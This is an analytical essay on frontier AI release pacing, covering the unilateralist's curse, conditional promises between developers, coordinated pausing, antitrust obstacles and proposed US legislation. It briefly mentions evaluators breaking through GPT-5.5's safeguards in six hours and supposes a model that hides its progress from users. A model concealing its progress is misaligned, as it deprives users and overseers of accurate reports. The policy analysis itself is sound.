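A developer can correct for this without speaking to the others by assuming that its own estimate is the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a simple case where the true value of an action and the errors in judging it both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people are able to act, the threshold for each rises to 0.54, and if four are, it rises to 1.

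Sharing evidence helps more. Suppose the five developers have equally good, independent evidence, and their errors follow a bell curve. If they act on the average of their estimates, the chance of a harmful release falls from 67% to about 3%. Bostrom and colleagues don't give this figure, but it follows from their model. A 20% chance of error means the true value lies 0.84 standard deviations below the point at which a developer would judge the release safe. Averaging five estimates divides the typical error by √5, so the same distance becomes 1.88 standard deviations, and an error that large happens about 3% of the time.

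Pooling helps much less if every developer relies on the same faulty test. In the worst case, they all make the same mistake, and the chance of a harmful release is 20%. Real developers' errors are somewhere between independent and fully shared. For example, AISI used the same simulated attack on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a fault in the simulation could mislead both companies.

Developers may also be unable to share everything, because evidence that a model can break into a particular system might help someone break in. And as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who have seen the same facts can still disagree about whether to go ahead.

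Even if A shares nothing, its restraint is evidence that a release may be unsafe. Suppose that before any testing, a release is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that each developer's tests are right 80% of the time. B's tests indicate that its model is safe, so B should be 80% confident that it is. B then learns that A's independent tests of a comparable model indicated the opposite. The two results cancel out, so B's confidence should drop to 50%, which is far too low for a product that could cause a catastrophe.

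In practice, A's restraint counts for more than this if A gives up a lot by waiting, for less if A's tests were poor, and for nothing if A is simply late. But a developer that releases because a rival has delayed for safety is responding to a warning by becoming less careful.

### Does the curse apply to companies?

A reader on the LessWrong forum, discussing *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objected that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good. This objection clearly matters for companies that sell AI, but it doesn't help B much. If B stands to earn a lot from a release, it is more likely than a disinterested judge to conclude that the release is safe, which increases p in the formula.

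*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the consensus have often been right, among them Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who wanted his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if everyone had deferred to the majority in the past, the overall effect might not have been good. They attribute this to other forces, such as hostile institutions, that were already suppressing unilateral action, so the curse may have pushed the world closer to the right amount of it.

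That explanation counts against B. Investors, customers and cheaper competitors put strong pressure on a frontier developer in 2026 to release its models. The forces that held back Semmelweis are hard to find in this market, so little offsets a tendency to release too many models.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the racing model, offers a more useful limit. It describes a researcher who finds a molecule that might cure malaria but might also have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because drug development has many later stages to catch such problems. Individuals don't all need to judge perfectly when institutions will correct their mistakes.

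Armstrong thinks the curse matters most when a disaster is unlikely but would be extremely severe, when regulation is weak, and when a technology is new. In 2016 he said future AI would meet all three conditions. Regulation has developed since then, but the American scheme for testing frontier models before release is voluntary.

His reasoning also suggests that how B releases its model matters. If B gives the model to vetted partners and watches what happens, B resembles the researcher who passes the molecule to the next stage. If B sells general access to the model on its own servers, B can withdraw it later, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5, but attackers may have used it by then. If B publishes the weights, nobody can undo a mistaken release.

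### The case for releasing

B can make a good case for going ahead, partly because its model may be weaker or better protected than A's. The risk depends on how much the finished product, with its safeguards, helps an attacker. If B's misuse classifiers stop people from using the dangerous capability, B's release doesn't shorten defenders' head start.

This argument can fully succeed, but B has to prove that it holds for its own product. Strict safeguards alone aren't proof, since AISI's researchers got past GPT-5.5's in six hours. If B's model is no more dangerous than models the public can already use, B can justify the release without mentioning A.

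Reconsidering the date may also favour B, because it might have waited a long time before A announced anything. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had people inside and outside the company attack the model, added tests for hacking and biology, and collected feedback from nearly 200 early partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. If B in the example finished its model eight weeks before A did, it will have waited 12 weeks when it releases the model in week 4, almost as long as A plans to wait.

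A useful test is whether B would have released on the same day if A had been selling its model too. If so, A's restraint didn't cause B's release, and it is unfair to call B an opportunist. But B's wait left defenders better prepared only if B used those 12 weeks to help them. Their head start would have begun eight weeks earlier if B's early partners had spent the time repairing software, but not if they only told B how to improve the product.

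A more troubling argument is that A can keep using the model for its own research, which gives it a private advantage. METR estimated that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that this estimate refers to an internal model rather than the one Anthropic sells, though the two are fairly close in capability.

At that rate, a developer could do about 30 weeks of research during a 16-week delay. Some of the gain would come from models that competitors also have, but A could still end the delay with a much larger lead. People who worry about one company gaining too much power have good reason to dislike this.

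General release is a poor remedy, however. B can speed up its research by using its model internally, without selling it. Selling the model helps B catch up mainly by bringing in money for more computers, and it doesn't slow A's research. General release does let independent researchers examine a model of this class, which is valuable when they would otherwise have to rely on A's reports. But B could achieve much of that by giving access only to those researchers.

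Release can also help defenders whom A has left out. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations by early May, while OpenAI was taking a more open approach. OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments, and allied countries apply for versions of its models with fewer restrictions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that such cyber capabilities can also strengthen defensive work and help security teams respond faster.

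This is the best argument for B to act in week 4, but it supports trusted access rather than general release. If B gives its model to hundreds of additional defenders and keeps it from the public until week 16, more people can use the remaining 12 weeks, which adds to the benefit of A's delay. General release reaches even more defenders, including those too small to pass any vetting process. But it also reaches attackers on the same day, unless B relies on classifiers that hinder defenders too.

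### Would a duty to wait give rivals a veto?

The broadest objection is that a duty to match every rival's delay would let any developer stop the whole industry. A could withhold its model for two years because its managers were unusually timid, or because it wanted more time to use the model privately while its competitors sold nothing. If A never explained itself, B would have to wait without being able to examine A's reason.

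Bostrom and colleagues call this same problem spoiling. One of their examples is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe release to be dangerous, and all five have to agree before anyone may go ahead, the chance that someone blocks a safe and useful model is again 67%.

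So B has no general duty to wait as long as A does. A rule that lets the most cautious developer decide for everyone is as prone to error as one that lets the most reckless developer decide, although the errors may not be equally serious. A safe model released four months late can still be useful, while a release that causes a disaster may do permanent damage.

A developer can take a rival's restraint seriously without accepting a duty to match its delay. It can find out what worried the rival, test its own model for the same thing, and explain why it reached a different conclusion. The rival's restraint should count for less if the rival refuses to give a reason, or if the work it was waiting for is finished. This approach gives the rival some influence over the developer's decision but no power to block it.

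### What would B have to show?

A release can be justified without counting as pacing. If B's model is well protected and helps many hospitals, B can defend the release on those grounds without claiming to slow anything down.

If A and B have comparable models, taking turns releasing them does little to pace the industry as a whole, because the public gains the dangerous capability as soon as either company releases its model. B might reply that taking turns halves the number of new models the public gets, but the model held back would have added little risk once the other was on sale.

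ChinaTalk counts only slower growth in capability as pacing. B would have to show that it was improving its models more slowly than it could have, for example by postponing a training run or using fewer computers. Amodei wants Congress to require a 60-to-90-day wait, which regulators could extend, before new models help to build their successors, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That wait would also count. Selling a finished model doesn't show that B has slowed down, and if B spends the income on computers, it will probably improve its models faster.

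B could release in week 4 and still meet Amodei's definition, which requires adequate time for safety work, if it had started that work early enough and outside evaluators approved. A's restraint wouldn't count in B's favour, because the definition concerns B's model and safeguards. Amodei's proposed law is similar, since it would let the authorities stop a model that fell short of the safety standards for its level of capability. A's restraint may even make "adequate" a higher standard for B, because only B's safeguards would keep attackers from using the capability.

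If "pacing" means delayed or staged release, whether B paced its release depends partly on its original schedule. If B had planned to release in week 12 and moved the date to week 4 after A announced its delay, B shortened its own wait, which is the opposite of pacing. If B kept to a date it had chosen before A's announcement and spent the time on safety checks or on opening access in steps, it could reasonably call that pacing. But it could not then also claim that it released because A was holding back.

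Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, has asked for a stricter standard. After OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily slowed some of their work in August, he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies should use the extra time to build serious preventative controls. B would meet this standard only if it had published a rule for its release dates before A made its decision, and if outsiders could check that B had followed it. Adler objected to ad hoc slowdowns, and an ad hoc decision to release sooner is even further from what he wanted.

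## Can developers make their restraint depend on one another's?

A developer can promise to hold back a model for as long as its rivals hold back theirs, which is easier than promising to wait alone. But this achieves little if an important rival doesn't make the same promise, and somebody has to check that everyone is keeping it. An agreement between competitors to delay their products may also be illegal.

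### "I will wait if you wait"

Suppose Developers A and B each have a dangerous model and must choose between selling it now and spending four months on safeguards. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for A:

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10 | 0 |
| **A releases** | 8 | 4 |

A prefers that both wait, but if it waits while B releases, it loses customers and gets very little safety in return. If *p* is the chance that B waits, A does better by waiting when

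10p + 0(1 − p) > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 2/3. A therefore has to be fairly sure of B.

With a conditional promise, A waits only until B releases, so it risks losing a few weeks of sales instead of four months. The outcome in which A waits and B releases might then be worth 3 instead of 0, and A should wait if p is above 1/3.

This isn't enough if selling alone is very profitable. If A could get 12 by releasing while B waited, it would release even if it were certain that B would wait. Only losses in later rounds could then deter it. If B responded by never waiting again, A would gain 2 now and lose 6 in every later round. The expected loss exceeds the gain if each round has more than a one-in-four chance of leading to another.

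*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines this kind of threat between firms that care only about profit. In its model, the prospect of a later race can lead both firms to hold back now. But a race remains a stable outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. Each firm races because it expects the other to, so changing those expectations is important.

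*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to this picture. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A game is a poor substitute for a company with shareholders and regulators, but if companies behave similarly, the developer that is behind will be the most likely to break a conditional promise.

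### What if one developer never joins?

Developer C also has a comparable model but refuses to promise anything. If A and B promised to wait only while every developer with a comparable model waits, C's refusal frees them both, and all three companies can release immediately without breaking a promise. If A and B leave C out of the condition, they keep waiting while C releases its model and takes their customers, and defenders lose their head start.

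The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that if one lab slows to the pace that would suit the whole group, the others will slow only part of the way. In the model, an accord that leaves each lab free to decide how much of its computing power goes into research doesn't slow the race at all.

A and B could reduce C's influence by each promising to wait four weeks whatever happened, and up to 16 weeks if the others waited too. C could then shorten the delay but not remove it.

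Several developers could have been C in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to September's call for a slowdown without endorsing it, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Chinese developers could also stay out, although delaying American releases would slow them somewhat too.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Their factors correspond closely to the numbers in the example:

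| Factor | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the others to cooperate | A high *p* |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | The 10 is large |
| Low exposure | A developer that cooperates alone loses little | The 0 rises to 3 |
| Low advantage | A developer that exploits the others gains little | The 8 does not become 12 |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates | The 4 is small |

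By late 2026, shared downside was probably the most favorable of the five. The attack on Hugging Face had shown that one company's failure could bring suspicion on the whole industry. Trust was much weaker, since OpenAI's leaders complained that they couldn't tell whether other developers followed comparable standards. Exposure was also high, because American developers were only a few months apart.

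Askell and colleagues suggested four ways to make cooperation more likely: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to higher standards. Joint research could reduce the advantage of racing as well as build trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the extreme case, in which fully open research slows labs to the pace they would set if they coordinated. But real labs publish late and keep some work private, and what they do publish also informs foreign rivals.

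A weakness of the whole approach is that it depends on another round. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single game, which would reduce the incentive to cooperate. If a developer thinks its next model will automate AI research and put it permanently ahead, it won't worry much about a rival's threat to race next year.

They also asked why drug companies don't compete by cutting safety, even though they too gain by reaching the market early. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. This supports restraining AI developers by law as well as through their own promises.

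### The coordinated pausing scheme

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme that makes a pause depend on a failed safety test. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a study of antitrust law, describes a version in which developers sign a contract. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each developer has a third party test its models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer notifies the others.
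3. That developer pauses certain research and development.
4. The others pause the development and deployment of similar models, and don't publish related research.
5. The pause continues until the developers meet certain safety conditions.

Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of a coordinated pause. In "voluntary pausing", developers promise nothing and no law requires them to stop, but they face public pressure if they carry on. A contract between developers would bind them much more firmly than public pressure. A legislature could also require the pause by law, so developers would not need each other's consent.

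The scheme deals fairly well with the worry that one timid developer could stop the whole industry, because A has to produce a failed test before B is obliged to wait. A developer also has less to lose by being honest than it did under Anthropic's old policy, because it does not have to pause alone if it admits its model is dangerous.

But a trailing developer might be pleased to fail a test if the result also stopped the leader, which is a good reason to have outsiders run the tests. The contract would also need to define "similar" clearly, because B would have a strong financial motive to argue that its model was different.

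### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

Askell and colleagues compare a safety race to a price war. In both, companies would be better off if they cooperated. But customers benefit from a price war, and competition law protects them by barring companies from agreeing to end it. The difficulty is letting companies cooperate on safety without also letting them run a cartel.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, written by a law firm, explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways:

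- **Illegal in itself (per se).** Courts condemn price fixing and plain agreements to limit output without examining their effects in the market.
- **Rule of reason.** If a restriction belongs to a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

A court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to produce better models more slowly. If the court saw no other purpose in the agreement, a safety argument would be unlikely to save it. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that price competition between engineers was unsafe. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of antitrust law, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts.

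The wording and structure of an agreement therefore matter. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, and that they could have stressed common safety protocols and treated later releases as a side effect.

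Other lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He thinks the law protects such agreements as restrictions that support a legitimate project.

A company that slows down entirely on its own is much safer legally, because Section 1 requires an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* concludes that a voluntary pause, with no express or implied agreement, is unlikely to meet that requirement. By this reasoning, Anthropic could postpone its own training run without much legal difficulty.

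Saying "I will wait if you wait" is riskier. If A announces this publicly and B then waits, a plaintiff could argue that the two companies had an implied agreement. No court appears to have decided such a case about AI, but a similar argument appears in a lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026.

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make AI subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence was that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also cited July's open letter.

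Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a pact to delay particular products. The plaintiffs also accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety, or ask the government for regulation or an exemption, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports. They object only to companies acting together.

The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and agreed not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic. The carmakers were protecting themselves from having to make cleaner cars, whereas AI developers would be delaying products to make them safer. Still, the case shows that an agreement to limit technical progress can count as a cartel in Europe, even if it doesn't cover prices. The EU's top antitrust official argued in September that competition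 itself reduces the risks of AI (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

### Exemptions, safe harbours and guidance

Amodei suggested that the US government could mediate talks between developers, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The proposals that followed would offer quite different amounts of protection:

- **An exemption** would come from Congress and take some conduct outside antitrust law.
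- **A safe harbour** would protect cooperation that met stated conditions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research partial protection.
- **Guidance** would tell companies how federal agencies intend to enforce the law. Courts could find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs could still sue.
- **A business-review letter** would give the Justice Department's view of one proposed arrangement.

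Companies had less guidance than usual on collaborating with competitors in 2026. The Biden administration had withdrawn the guidelines in December 2024, and the Trump administration had asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Officials reacted coolly to the idea of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. He suspected that established companies wanted protection from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* noted that he was giving his personal opinion.

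Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said the administration was considering updating its 2014 guidance on cybersecurity, and that any frontier developer could have a meeting. None had asked for one by September 17, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October 7, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

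Under the 2014 guidance, companies can usually share technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack or ways to block one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the same approach could cover incident reports and flaws in AI models, but would not necessarily cover release dates or the speed of development.

Some cooperation can start without an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no exemption for those talks. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law allows legitimate cooperation on safety.

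Developers can probably make their restraint depend on one another's when they share a jailbreak or a training fault. If one developer finds that its model hides its progress from users, it can warn another, which can then decide for itself whether to delay. The second developer would be responding to evidence, which is easier to defend than an agreement about dates. A full contract to pause would be much harder to justify without help from Congress.

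### What embedded evaluators would check

A conditional promise is worth little if A can't tell whether B is waiting. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that evaluators embedded in each developer would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. To check a promise to wait, they would also need training schedules, computing records and access logs.

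Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Holland & Knight points out that this step doesn't require competitors to coordinate. Each developer could admit evaluators separately and let them publish a simple finding on whether it had kept its stated pause. A and B would each learn whether the other had kept its pause, and they wouldn't have to exchange commercial plans.

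Anthropic committed to the arrangement on September 12, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. The White House Accord later encouraged similar steps across the industry. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR's published findings on the speed of Anthropic's progress show that outsiders can learn something this way.

However, the access is still incomplete, as thezvi reports, and the public has not seen much of METR's evidence. Some secrecy is reasonable, but it weakens a conditional promise because a competitor has to trust the evaluators' conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

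*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a more basic objection. The government requires banks to have supervisors and can impose heavy fines, but an evaluator invited by a company can do little if the company ignores the advice. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If investors in AI companies paid them well, their independence would suffer in another way. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

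A law could address part of this by requiring companies to give evaluators access and letting a public agency appoint the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. But few people outside the frontier companies have the necessary skills, so evaluators would probably still move between evaluation work and jobs at those companies.

### Amodei's five principles

By November, Amodei wanted Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory. That is one of five principles he proposed for a federal law, which would apply only to frontier companies:

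| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and regulators can block unacceptable models |
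| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model can't help build its successors for 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Regulators can block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety |

These principles come from the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Diario TI describes in detail. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, so a company could not avoid the law by not releasing a dangerous model.

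The speed limit is the most unusual proposal. It would impose a wait, which a qualified agency could extend, but a company could still use the new model for safety work during that time. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei called it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", referring to the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

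A rough calculation shows why the comparison fits. Suppose research goes *k* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the wait lasts *W* days. During the wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken *W/k* days with the new one. If they haven't finished the successor by then, the rule delays it by

W − W/k = W(1 − 1/k)

| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
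|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore has little effect when a new model barely helps with research, but delays the next model by nearly the whole waiting period when the new model helps enormously. Suppose a model doubles the speed of research, and the developer using it would produce a new generation every 120 days without the rule. Under the 90-day rule, each cycle would take 165 days, so the developer would produce about 2.2 generations a year instead of 3.

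This is a much stronger limit than the 14 days Anthropic is trying on itself. The law would also require the same wait from every company after it developed such a model, so A wouldn't have to guess whether B was waiting.

The rule needs a careful definition of "much more capable". Otherwise, a company could avoid the waiting period by building a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a full wait. They would also have to decide which work counts as safety research.

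Amodei preferred capability thresholds to limits on computing power for the fifth principle, but he proposed none and left a qualified agency to set them. He welcomed OpenAI's perplexity score as a step towards a common measure, although its weaknesses would make it a poor threshold on its own.

### Should companies set their own pace?

Karpf thinks the public shouldn't trust AI companies to design their own regulation, even if their leaders mean well. He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

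Karpf was writing about the September essay. Amodei's November proposal addresses some of this criticism, because it would make the rules compulsory and let regulators block Anthropic's own models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei now argues that one company backing out of a voluntary commitment is enough to endanger the public. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even if they follow the new rules.

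Anthropic's lobbying is a reason for caution, however. In November, Amodei argued that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. But according to Diario TI, a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said the company's lobbying aimed for minimal oversight, whatever its essays proposed. If Anthropic supports strict rules in public and weaker ones in Congress, legislators will reasonably pay more attention to the draft bill.

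Zuckerberg thinks customers already give developers enough reason to be careful, because people won't buy a dangerous product. This argument works best for obvious faults. Askell and colleagues point out that customers usually can't judge how safe a complex AI system is, and that many of the people it harms may never have bought it. A hospital that uses only A's model can still be attacked with B's.

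### Would rules protect the leading companies?

Others share Ferguson's suspicion that safety rules would keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a small group of companies with similar commercial interests could not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic.

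Amodei's plan reduces the problem by exempting smaller companies. But a newcomer would face the rules as soon as it reached the frontier, when it would probably have much less money than Anthropic or OpenAI for tests and evaluators. The established companies could also influence the thresholds. A capability limit set just above Anthropic's current model, for example, would do more to hold back a fast-growing challenger than to make Anthropic safer.

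These are good reasons to keep companies from choosing the thresholds, and perhaps to subsidise testing for new entrants, but they are weaker reasons to reject a waiting period altogether. If a newcomer's model could speed up development of the next generation, the company's small size doesn't make that model less dangerous.

### Will the US government slow down?

The Trump administration has so far refused to require a slowdown. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He has also argued that strict rules would hold back American companies and help China catch up.

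Amodei's reply is to slow China by other means. He wants the US to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and protect American models from theft and distillation. A larger lead would give American companies more time to be careful. This could work for an American waiting period, but it makes an agreement with China harder. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, objected that a global safety framework excluding China "is not quite global".

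Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts expect the proposals to still allow the most dangerous advances. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI instead. A ban would avoid arguments about how many days a company should wait, but Congress would need to define superintelligence and find a way to tell whether a system would meet that definition before anyone built it.

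Amodei's principles are still an outline for legislation. In June, Anthropic published a draft bill on testing frontier models, and Amodei proposed that regulators treat the models like aircraft and block any that failed strict safety tests, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic Üst Yöneticisi Amodei'den yapay zeka için bağlayıcı düzenleme çağrısı*. His November essay also supports MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, three measures to tighten chip controls. These would help preserve the American lead but would not make any American company wait.

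Members of Congress will have to reintroduce any bill, including the Sanders and Casar ban, that has not passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027. Europe has moved further. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, argues that much of what Amodei proposed in September had been law there since August 2025.
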